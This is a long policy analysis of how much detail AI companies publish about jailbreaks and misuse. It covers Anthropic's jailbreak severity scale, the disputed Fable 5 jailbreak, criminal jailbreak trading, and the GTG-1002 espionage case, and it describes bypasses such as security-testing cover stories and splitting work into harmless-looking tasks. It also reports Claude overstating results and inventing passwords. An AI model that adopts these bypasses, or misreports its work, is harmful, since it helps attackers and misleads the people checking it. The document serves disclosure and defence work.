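| Capability gain | 0–4 | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | 0–2 | Works on a single vulnerability | Works across many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | 0–2 | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
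| Discoverability | 0–2 | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The sum corresponds to one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks would be rated CJS-4, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). Demonstrating a common database attack that any tutorial covers would be CJS-0.

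If capability gain scores zero, the grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Otherwise the sum of the scores sets a minimum grade, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if other findings that remain open make the jailbreak more dangerous. Report writers should consider such combinations too, because a reader can combine this month's report with last year's.

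Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could. According to 新智元, this rates CJS-4 if an ordinary user stumbled on it, and CJS-2 if an expert needed elaborate prompts. Jailbreaking a present-day model to find the same flaw rates CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner already detects the flaw and people can find it without the model.

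The baseline will keep changing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, makes the same point about capabilities in general, noting that what is advanced today may later be commonplace for defenders. For a misuse report, this is mostly a reason to wait before publishing a detail, since one that is dangerous in March may be harmless the following spring. But if a bypass keeps working while the models behind it become stronger, the published detail gives attackers access to more capability than it did when the company approved it.

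Anthropic designed CJS to grade jailbreaks, but its discoverability axis can also be used to estimate how much publication would raise a jailbreak's score. A jailbreak scores 0 on that axis if a trusted finder keeps it confidential, and the full 2 if it is already public. Publishing a working account can therefore add up to two points out of ten, even though the model hasn't changed. The increase will often be smaller in a misuse case, because the technique was first found by an attacker, not a trusted finder. Mitchell describes a middle band for techniques that standard red-team effort would find. Many attackers' pretexts presumably belong there, so publishing them would add one point.

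Publishing a technique shouldn't change the scores on the other axes much. Anthropic scores ease of weaponization assuming the attacker already has the instructions, so publishing them doesn't affect that score. Breadth and capability gain depend on the technique and the model. When capability gain is zero, publication doesn't raise the rating, which matches the intuition that a trick for getting harmless answers is safe to publish.

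However, a single axis with three values is a crude way to choose a detail level. A level 2 account and a level 5 account of the same jailbreak are both "public" in some sense, and Anthropic's text doesn't cover partly published techniques. The scale also applies only to cyber misuse. The fraud group falls outside it because Anthropic says its cyber classifiers don't cover scams without malware. A writer can borrow the axes for a fraud or biology case but should not quote a CJS level for it.

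Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises more general objections to severity scores. It compares CJS with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the 0 to 10 scale for software flaws on which Anthropic modelled CJS. That scale measures how bad a flaw could be, not how likely anyone is to use it, and security teams that patched in order of severity wasted much of their effort. Software security eventually added a separate score that predicts how likely a flaw is to be exploited in the next 30 days, but jailbreaks have no equivalent. Resilient Cyber also points out that CJS doesn't account for where a jailbreak is used, though the same jailbreak has different consequences in a customer-service chatbot and in an agent with access to a company's servers.

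The other worry is that developers may score jailbreaks of their own models too low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who support the CJS draft, note that developers have a reason to do so because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. But a company that pushes a jailbreak's score down to CJS-0 also loses its best argument for keeping the details secret.

### Diffusion, and three other axes from CNAS

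CNAS proposed four axes on 26 June 2026, a few days before Anthropic's draft came out. Universality is much the same as breadth, except that it extends across fields, from cyber to biology. Depth, which has no counterpart in CJS, measures whether the jailbreak holds for one exchange, a long conversation or an agent working for hours on its own. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the resulting content is, from material already available to severe harms otherwise out of reach.

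Diffusion, meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, is the most useful of these factors here. CNAS divides it into several levels, from a jailbreak held by a single sophisticated team, to one shared among moderately capable groups, to an openly published technique, and then to an openly published prompt.

The last two steps correspond fairly well to levels 3 and 5 of the detail scale. CJS as published would give a technique its full discoverability score once it is public, so a company that had already described the mechanism would see no added risk in printing the prompt. CNAS's axis shows that added risk. It also lets the writer describe how widely the technique was known before the report. In the fraud case, one group has the pretext, and perhaps the reseller's other customers do too. A level 3 report moves the case straight to "technique published openly", skipping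 the stage at which groups share it privately.

CNAS wrote its axes for government officials deciding how to respond to a jailbreak, and it offers no points, weights or worked examples. Two people could agree that diffusion has risen and still disagree about whether it matters. But its wording is better than Anthropic's on the narrow question of how much detail to publish.

### Fable 5: a dispute about uplift

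Both proposals came out of a June 2026 case in which a company and a government looked at the same jailbreak and reached opposite conclusions about how much it would help attackers.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but has much stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the US government. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models. Because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, it suspended the models for everyone.

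In its defence, Anthropic reports that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap Claude model from an earlier generation. If that is correct, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says the company also told officials that the technique was simple and didn't reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems.

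Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, largely agreed. She told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the report's contents. According to Fortune (2026), she thinks the jailbreak was easy, but that Fable's value to people defending systems outweighs the risk of attackers using it.

Officials saw the matter as far more serious. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes the administration's concern that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report in which one official said Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. By the officials'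 account, the uplift was enormous, because Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep Mythos-level hacking away from the public. Officials also complained that Anthropic had brushed off their concerns, which a source close to the company denied.

The two accounts may concern different evidence. Anthropic tested the results in Amazon's report. It had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer, but it named the models it used, and anyone with access to them and the report could repeat the comparison. The government's broader claim rests partly on work by five unnamed companies, and officials haven't published that work. While the model was still offline, CNAS described the severity as contested.

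The comparison also shows only that the outputs in the report were ordinary. Reproducing them can't show whether the same technique could have produced something extraordinary on a harder target. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities and reached only routine defensive work. 新智元 concludes that the jailbreak would have scored zero for capability gain and so been rated CJS-0, which would have made the shutdown unnecessary. But the zero rule stops the grading before anyone scores breadth, and a finder's first few examples are rarely the worst that a technique can do. Before using the rule, an assessor should try the technique on tasks that weaker models fail.

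The episode ended without a public finding on who was right. The Commerce Department let selected organisations back in on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick noted in a letter, quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks proactively. Anthropic added the new classifier, which flags more ordinary coding by mistake, and later opened a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic says the government's AI testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

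By then the technique was already public. It was short enough for Fortune to print in full on 15 June, so that article is clearly a level 5 account. The article probably did very little damage, because nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5 that week, the company retrained its classifier before the model came back, and weaker models would do the same work anyway. If the government was right about what the technique could give access to, the suspension did more to limit the damage than anyone's judgement about publishing.

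A company can use the same method of comparison before publishing an account of a bypass, by giving the attacker's underlying requests, without the bypass, to several weaker or openly available models. If those models comply, the bypass saves an attacker no effort on that task. In the fraud case, some free model would probably write the messages to victims without being given a pretext.

Such tests depend on what a company counts as a jailbreak. When a well-known jailbreaker using the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the safety systems, because a true one would have to give meaningful help with high-risk activities. The spokesperson described the method as coaxing the model to carry on after conversational refusals, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. The spokesperson's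 definition includes the uplift test, so a pretext that helps a fraud group harm its victims might not count as a jailbreak.

### Do attackers reuse published jailbreaks?

All of this assumes that attackers read published techniques and try them. Early evidence suggested that they did, with poor results. In January 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a handful of cases in which people had copied publicly available jailbreak prompts into Gemini and added their own request, usually for malicious code. Gemini mostly refused. Google found little sign of attackers building more sophisticated techniques of their own. These findings are nearly two years old, cover one company's model, and include only the attempts Google noticed.

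By mid-2026 there was a visible trade in jailbreaks. The *Flash Report* from ZeroFox, a company that monitors criminal forums, covers the days around the release of Fable 5. On 8 June a Telegram user claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all the major models. On 10 June, the day after the release, a Russian-speaking forum member claimed to have got around Fable 5's restrictions on security topics, and posted a demonstration with the complete jailbreak file and an explanation. Another forum user said that Telegram channels and bots were selling jailbreak prompts cheaply.

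These are sellers' claims, and ZeroFox warns that it can't always verify what it collects. It doesn't report testing the file, and it found no Telegram offers for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 specifically. People who post such claims want customers or a reputation, and ZeroFox has a commercial interest in treating the posts as alarming because it sells monitoring of criminal forums.

Stevens covers a longer period, from July 2025 to July 2026, and a wider range of places, including code repositories and private messages. Her team found a forum post still advertising a ChatGPT prompt from 2023. The prompt may still work on some models, or the post may just never have been removed. More importantly, the team found that users had moved from fixed prompts to tools that retry automatically and test the same attack on several models. This evidence also comes from a vendor, in a summary of a longer report,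 and the summary doesn't include how many attempts succeeded.

Tools of that kind make old published details more useful to attackers. A technique with a 2% success rate was barely worth trying when a person had to paste each prompt by hand, but a program can run it against ten models overnight and keep whatever works. A description that seems outdated to the company that fixed the weakness may therefore still give attackers a technique worth adding to the program's list.

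Some people are learning how to jailbreak models rather than copying existing prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave refer to reports that the armed group Boko Haram has trained members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and planning attacks, but they don't say where the group's techniques came from.

None of this work traces a technique from a company's misuse report to a later attack. Such a link would be hard to find, because attackers who copy a pretext rarely say where they got it, and two groups can easily invent the same story about their profession. There is decent evidence that criminals collect and share public jailbreaks, weaker evidence that these jailbreaks work for them, and hardly any evidence on how much misuse reports add to the supply. The claims that publication "will arm criminals" and that criminals already have all the published techniques are both guesses.

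### Putting numbers on the fraud case

The guesses are at least easier to argue about when they are written as numbers. For the fraud group's pretext, the expected harm from publishing is:

number of readers who try it × share who could not have had it otherwise × success rate × harm per success

Suppose, using invented figures, that the company prints enough for readers to use the pretext, and that 200 of them try. Of these, 10% could not have got it any other way, so the report changes the behaviour of 20 people. The pretext works for 30% of them, which means six new successful frauds. If each does $20,000 of harm, the expected harm is $120,000.

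| Situation at publication | Success rate | New successes | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix yet | 30% | 6 | $120,000 |
| Company's own model fixed | 2% | 0.4 | $8,000 |
| Own model fixed, another developer's still open | 15% | 3 | $60,000 |

Fixing the model reduces the harm by a factor of fifteen. But if the pretext also works on another developer's model, some of the 20 readers will use that one instead, and half of the original harm comes back. The company that wrote the report can't see those frauds in its own data, so it would look at its 2% and conclude that publishing had been safe.

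The expected harm depends even more on the share of readers who could not have got the pretext elsewhere, which is the number that is hardest to estimate from the evidence on criminal forums. If a dozen Telegram channels already sold the pretext, the share might be 1%, and the expected harm would be $12,000 even with no fix. If nobody else had it, the share would be 100% and the expected harm would be $1.2 million.

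The writer controls the level of detail, which affects how many readers try the method and how many succeed. If the report stopped at level 3 and readers had to invent their own version of the pretext, the success rate before a fix might drop from 30% to 10%, and the harm might drop to $40,000. The drop could be much smaller if readers can easily rebuild the wording. Whether $40,000 or $60,000 is too much depends on how much the same sentence saves people defending against fraud.

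A calculation like this suits fraud, where harms are frequent but limited. Maple and colleagues rejected it for their own benchmark and judged each disclosure by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. They also treated every decision as irreversible, because nobody can take back a published result. For indiscriminate weapons, they expect never to publish anything more specific than results pooled across all the models.

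In principle, an expected value can include a catastrophe. If each of 200 readers had a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 billion of harm, the expected harm would be $2 million. If the chance were one in a hundred million, it would be $20,000, less than for the fraud pretext before a fix. The result in a weapons case depends on which chance is closer to the truth, and a writer could not learn that from a forum study or a test on weaker models.

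## Judging how much a detail would help defenders

Besides the harm figures for the fraud pretext, the calculation must include the harm that the same account prevents, which depends on who reads it. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic names other developers, governments and civil society among the readers it hopes to help. Most of these readers have no use for a detailed account of the bypass.

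| Reader | What they can act on | Bypass detail they need |
|---|---|---|
| Other AI developers | How the bypass works, examples to test, signs of the abuse in traffic | Level 3, sometimes 4 or 5 |
| Security teams | Indicators, and what attackers do inside a network | Level 1 |
| Governments | How severe the misuse is, how common, and who is behind it | Level 1 or 2 |
| The public | That it happened, whether it affects them, what the company did | Level 1 |

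A 2025 espionage case is a good test of this table because several kinds of reader said publicly what they had wanted from the report but didn't find.

### The GTG-1002 report

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a hacking group that it attributes, with high confidence, to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group built software around Claude Code to attack targets that human operators chose. Claude scanned each target's systems, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The group tried to break into roughly thirty organisations and succeeded with a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

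The attackers got past Claude's safeguards with a cover story about legitimate security testing and by splitting the work into small tasks that each looked routine. Anthropic described this at level 3 and quoted none of the wording. It gave far more detail about the attack itself, which it divided into six phases. In one example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. But Anthropic named none of the hacking tools and published no indicators.

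### Other developers

Another developer can turn even this short account of the bypass into tests. The attackers split their work into steps that looked harmless on their own, so a classifier that evaluates each request separately would have nothing to block. The developer can check whether its own classifiers work this way or evaluate whole sessions. It can also write a few hundred requests, with and without a cover story, and compare how often its model complies with each version.

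But Anthropic's two public accounts of the cover story conflict. In the full report, the operators claimed to work for security firms, while in the shorter summary that Anthropic published with it, they told Claude that it was the employee. Defenders would test whether a model believes what users say about themselves if they relied on the first account, and whether it behaves differently in an assigned role if they relied on the second. Anthropic could have resolved the conflict with a more careful sentence at the same level of detail.

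A developer can replay the real conversations to test whether its filters catch this attacker, and not just its own imitation of one. This is the only use of the conversations that a description can't replace, and only companies that run such filters can do it, so there is little reason to publish the text for everyone else.

Developers can also learn from what Anthropic observed. At the peak of the activity, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, and submitted far more data than it received as text, because Claude was analysing stolen files. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, described the company's detection systems to Congress in December 2025. His written testimony, in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), mentions classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules, a standard format for patterns that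 identify malicious material. One of these systems flagged the abuse within two weeks of the first confirmed attack.

None of this helps anyone get past a refusal, but attackers could use it to avoid notice by sending requests more slowly. The French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's 2026 report already did something similar, rotating stolen API keys so that the traffic blended in with the key owners' own.

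### Security teams and the missing indicators

Security teams complained about the GTG-1002 report. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote, in a post that appears in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, that the report had no indicators, that existing tools already detected all the techniques, and that it contained nothing a defender could act on. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a consultant called Kostas T, who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". It also quoted an offensive security specialist known as djnn, who listed what such reports normally contain, including domain names, file hashes (fingerprints that identify a file), the tools used and recommendations for defenders. The news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer, according to an article collected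 by the AI Incident Database.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know which tasks AI had actually sped up. She also asked for prompts, code samples, failures and friction points.

| What critics wanted | Would it reveal more about the bypass? | What Anthropic provided |
|---|---|---|
| Domains, addresses, file hashes | No | Shared privately; published for most cyber cases in 2026 |
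| Tools and techniques | No | Some, in June 2026 |
| Failures and human involvement | Hardly | Some in the report, more in interviews and testimony |
| Prompts | Yes, to level 4 or 5 | None in the report or the June 2026 follow-up |

Of the critics, only Easterly asked for prompts. Anthropic could have given the others nearly everything they wanted without adding any detail about how the group got past Claude's safeguards.

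Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had signed information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to make them public. Graham later added that the recipients included other frontier AI labs. One plausible reason for holding indicators back is that publishing them lets attackers learn which of their servers investigators have found. But an organisation without such an agreement had no way to check whether the same group had been in its network.

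Beaumont's two complaints are also in tension. If existing tools detect everything the group did, defenders don't need new indicators to stop similar attacks, but they would still need them to find out whether this group had already got in. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations as appropriate, but it only saw the attacks that went through Claude, and a state-sponsored group probably has other operations.

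Anthropic provided more of what Easterly wanted to know about failures. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. Klein said that people built the surrounding software and that this was the hardest part. Such details can help a security team even if the report includes no prompts. For instance, an agent that tries invented passwords will probably leave a trail of failed logins.

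Nearly seven months after the report, Anthropic's study *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gave more technical detail. According to the study, the group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and connected it to openly available hacking tools. In one intrusion, Claude exploited a flaw in a public web server to reach the victim's internal cloud systems, collected keys and access tokens, and used them to move further in. A company can check its own logs for a web server that suddenly starts requesting credentials. By the time the study came out, the servers and domains from September 2025 would probably have been much less useful to look for.

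Indicators lose their value faster when attackers use AI. In 2026, Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. A published file hash for such a group's malware may be out of date within hours. The group also used workflows that researched and registered new domains for its phishing emails. Attackers can't change their behaviour as easily, because an intruder who wants a ministry's email still has to reach the mail system.

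### Governments and the public

A letter from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) shows what one government reader took from the GTG-1002 report. The committee's chairman and two subcommittee chairmen wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 26 November 2025 to ask him to testify. They repeated the number of targets, the ten days Anthropic took to respond, Claude's share of the work and the problem of made-up results. They concluded for themselves that a capable state could now carry out an operation like this with American commercial AI, even when the provider has strong safeguards.

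Two representatives who asked questions at the hearing three weeks later did not need to know how the attackers had worded their requests. Andy Ogles asked Graham whether the case was an early warning and where the country's defences fell short, and Josh Brecheen asked how the government could improve threat intelligence sharing.

Legislators did need the numbers to be right. Anthropic first wrote in its summary that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often multiple per second, a rate hundreds of times lower. A network engineer might have doubted the first figure, but a legislator deciding how urgent the problem was would have had little reason to. Easterly's question about which tasks AI had sped up also matters, because a government can't work out from AI's 80 to 90% share of the work how much less the group would have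 achieved with ordinary automation. Klein answered that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people.

For most of the public, level 1 is enough. People want to know whether someone stole their data, whether the company stopped the operation, and what it changed afterwards. In fraud cases they need more detail about the scam so that they can recognise similar messages, but they don't need to know how the fraudsters got a model to write them.

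### What 832 banned accounts can show

A single case can show a government how severe misuse has become, but not how common it is. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only banned accounts with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that security teams already use. ATT&CK groups specific techniques under 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or stealing data.

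For each account, the researchers wrote a summary of the activity, extracted the techniques it described and matched them to the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 different techniques.

| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
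| Disabling or weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

The study also puts 84.4% of the accounts under "defense evasion", which in ATT&CK means hiding from the victim's security software. Readers could easily mistake this for getting past Claude's safeguards. The study doesn't break down how the accounts got past those safeguards, so as an account of bypasses it barely reaches level 1.

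Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the threat (the person's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection), up to 35 for what the model could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or possible impact. They add these points, whereas traditional risk formulas multiply. Suppose an account scores 25 for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact, because investigators found no victim. Multiplying would give zero even if the account had produced working malware, while adding gives 55. The score therefore ranks cases by how much concern they deserve and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

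The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Account discovery, looking for valid user accounts inside a network the attacker has already entered, became 8.9% more frequent, while phishing fell by 8.6%. The 54 accounts that used AI to move through networks scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

A security team can use these results to set priorities without seeing any prompts. If attackers increasingly use AI after breaking in, a company should watch more closely for unusual activity in its own user accounts rather than focus only on blocking phishing emails. The mapping also lets the team look up each technique in a catalogue it already uses to organise its defences.

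Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) used an earlier version of the data, which covered 793 actors according to SOCRadar, a security company. Verizon found that most AI-assisted malware used well-known techniques, with a median of 55 known examples of malware that did the same thing. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. These figures are good evidence for Beaumont's view that existing detections cover most of this activity, and they reassure defenders much more precisely than a general statement that the attacks were unsophisticated.

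However, the most dangerous case in the sample looks ordinary when mapped to ATT&CK. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It was unusual because its software let Claude carry out one step after another by itself, and ATT&CK has no entry for this. Anthropic is discussing additions to the catalogue with MITRE, which maintains it. The number of techniques is also a poor measure of skill. The least skilled attackers used about 16 and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

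The numbers are weaker evidence of how common misuse is. They cover only people whom Anthropic caught and whose cases it could describe well, which probably favours accounts that were active for longer. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. They don't give the total number of bans or users, so a government can learn from the study what caught attackers do with Claude, but not what share of users are attackers.

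### Who can repair a hosted model?

A software advisory is useful to the public because every user can install the update, although many are slow to do so. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws in their systems that the US government lists as under active attack, and that a full fix took a median of 43 days. Still, thousands of separate organisations have to install the update, and a public advisory is the only practical way to reach them all.

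Only the company that hosts a model can repair it, and that company can contact the few other large developers directly so they can test their own models. Publishing how a bypass works mostly informs readers who can copy it but can't fix anything. This is the main reason to publish less detail about a jailbreak than about a software flaw.

Anthropic's account of how thieves find API keys describes a form of access evasion in some detail, but it helps many readers because customers can fix the problem themselves. It lists public code, mobile apps, websites and chatbots among the places where thieves look for exposed keys. Any company that reads this can search its own products, cancel an exposed key and issue a new one.

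People outside the private lists could also use details of a jailbreak. A start-up may sell a modified open-weight model that is vulnerable to the same cover story as Claude, and have no agreement with Anthropic. Someone who runs such a model on their own computers is in effect its developer and can put a filter in front of it. Independent researchers can test models that nobody has checked and find out whether a fix still works after small changes to the jailbreak's wording. Customers who build agents on a hosted model can't retrain it, but they can limit which systems it can reach.

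Smaller organisations are also less able to make up for a missing warning. Michael Coates, a former security executive who testified alongside Graham, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that hospitals, schools and small businesses often rely on slow or manual security processes, and will increasingly face attacks once reserved for critical infrastructure. But they mostly need indicators and advice on defending their networks, and few of them could act on details of a jailbreak.

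This counterargument is strongest for small developers. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked roughly thirty AI companies within days repeated one successful method with small changes. A published report would have come too late, and a private warning would have helped only the companies on its recipient list. But a level 3 account gives even small developers most of the benefit, because they need to know what to test but can write the test requests themselves.

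Withholding details becomes less useful as attackers find the same methods independently. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen GTG-1002's way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, and freely available software reproduced much of it. Nobody has shown whether the 2025 report on GTG-1002 contributed to this spread.

### The other half of the fraud calculation

Suppose that five other developers have models on which the fraud group's pretext might work. Each has a 20% chance of using the account to prevent $50,000 of harm. The expected benefit of telling all five is:

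5 × 20% × $50,000 = $50,000

The company can achieve $40,000 of this benefit by privately warning four of the five developers. Publishing would then add only $10,000, from reaching the fifth. These figures are invented, like those on the harm side, but a real company that has already sent private warnings also shouldn't count their benefit again when it decides whether to publish.

| Situation at publication | Expected harm | Net result if nobody was warned | Net result if four were warned |
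|---|---|---|---|
| No fix yet | $120,000 | −$70,000 | −$110,000 |
| Company's own model fixed | $8,000 | +$42,000 | +$2,000 |
| Own model fixed, another developer's still open | $60,000 | −$10,000 | −$50,000 |

Before a fix, publishing does more harm than good in both columns. Once the company has fixed its own model, publishing does more good than harm, unless a second model is vulnerable. Private warnings don't change any of these results in this table, but they reduce the net benefit of publishing to only $2,000 in the one situation that favours it.

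A small error in the measured success rate could erase that margin. If the report enables 20 readers to try the pretext and each success does $20,000 of harm, the expected harm reaches the break-even point of $10,000 at a success rate of 2.5%. The company measured 2%, and it would need about 3,000 test attempts to tell the two rates apart with the usual 95% confidence. If nobody had been warned privately, the break-even rate would be 12.5%, and a much less precise test would be enough.

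The level of detail can also change the answer. A level 3 account published before the fix was expected to cause $40,000 of harm. That is less than the $50,000 benefit if nobody has been warned, but more than the $10,000 benefit that remains after four warnings.

The calculation so far counts only the five developers. Suppose there are also twenty small companies running open-weight models, each with a 20% chance of preventing $5,000 of harm. They add $20,000 to the benefit of publication, bringing it to $30,000. Publishing after the fix is then clearly worthwhile, but the benefit still doesn't outweigh $60,000 of harm through another developer's model.

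That $60,000 also depends on which developer is still vulnerable. If it is one of the four that received a warning, it may fix its model before the report comes out, which would prevent most of the extra harm. If it is the fifth, the developer and the fraudsters would learn of the weakness on the same day. The company would do better to find someone to warn at the fifth developer before publishing.

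## Deciding when to publish

In the fraud calculation, publishing the pretext was worthwhile only once the company had fixed its own model and no other developer's model was still vulnerable. A report's timing can therefore matter as much as its level of detail. People who find software flaws have argued for decades about when to publish them, and most now follow some version of the same procedure.

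Someone who finds a software flaw confirms it and reports it privately, usually to the maker, which releases a fix during an agreed embargo. The finder, the maker, or both then publish an advisory. If the maker does nothing, the finder publishes anyway once the embargo ends. Otherwise, a maker could keep a flaw secret forever by never fixing it.

### The current rules

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, has the simplest time limit. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it publishes flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC (2000) announced the same limit on a security mailing list. It may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, and later if the repair requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. Before publication, it informs people it trusts who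 can contribute to a solution, often including makers whose products aren't vulnerable.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has allowed more time but is now cutting it. Until this autumn, makers had 90 days to release a fix, and Project Zero waited 30 days after the fix before publishing so that users could install it. On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) announced a simpler rule in *Policy and Disclosure*. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after it reports a flaw, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Under the 90-day rule, publication comes 13 days later than before if the maker releases a fix on day 47, but 30 days earlier if it releases one on day 90. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using. The team has made exceptions to its deadlines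 five times in twelve years.

Anthropic, which uses its models to find flaws in other organisations' software, changed its disclosure rules three days after Project Zero did. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), software makers will have 30 days to deal with serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, instead of 90 days for both. The company acknowledges that, despite its old deadline, it still hasn't published some serious flaws it reported more than 90 days ago, and it is giving the people responsible for that software another 30 days.

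The international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), sets no time limit for disclosure. ISO and IEC, the two standards bodies that publish it, explain that no single process can suit every case, and they list a disclosure timeline as an optional part of a company's policy. A revision has been under way since September 2025.

NIST's *Federal Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* (2023) build on the standard and go further on technical detail. They advise US government agencies to publish a short summary of a flaw, without enough detail for readers to exploit it. But they also list proof-of-concept code, a small program that demonstrates a flaw, as helpful to include if people can use it to test their systems safely.

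| Body | Normal time limit | If attackers already use the flaw | Technical detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Probably sooner | No set level |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | 7 days | Full description, usually with proof-of-concept code |
| Anthropic, for other organisations' software | 30 or 45 days from January 2027 | 7 days | Full details 30 days after a fix |
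| ISO/IEC 29147 | None | No set limit | Enough for users to judge their risk |
| NIST | Usually after the fix | Early advice on reducing the risk | A summary that does not enable exploitation |

Project Zero also announces each flaw soon after reporting it, giving only the maker, product, date and deadline. For example, its *Reporting Transparency* list shows that Apple received a report about macOS Frameworks on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Willis (2025), who introduced the practice, described it as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". These announcements give early warning to companies that build the affected software into their own products. They are level 1 on the five-level scale.

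### Full disclosure and its critics

Supporters of full disclosure want anyone who finds a flaw to publish all the details at once, even if no fix exists. They argue that makers work faster under public pressure, and that users who know about a flaw can switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks. Secrecy protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. When CERT/CC introduced its 45-day rule, the security expert Alan Paller told Government Technology that the delay helped "the bad guys", who don't need 45 days. He also thought CERT/CC would face criticism whatever it did.

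CERT/CC takes a middle position. It considers a 45-day deadline hard enough for a large organisation to meet, and thinks that announcing flaws nobody is exploiting may not serve public safety. But it finds that when nobody publishes responsibly, the people who find flaws often get frustrated and feel they have to publish on their own to force the maker to act.

There is fairly good evidence that deadlines get makers to fix flaws promptly. Project Zero (2019) says its researchers had previously let makers choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. By July 2025, the team had reported 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline and had published only 95 of them without a fix, so it counts 95.5% as fixed in time. The figure is 96.9% since February 2015, a period in which makers could get 14 extra days if a fix was nearly ready.

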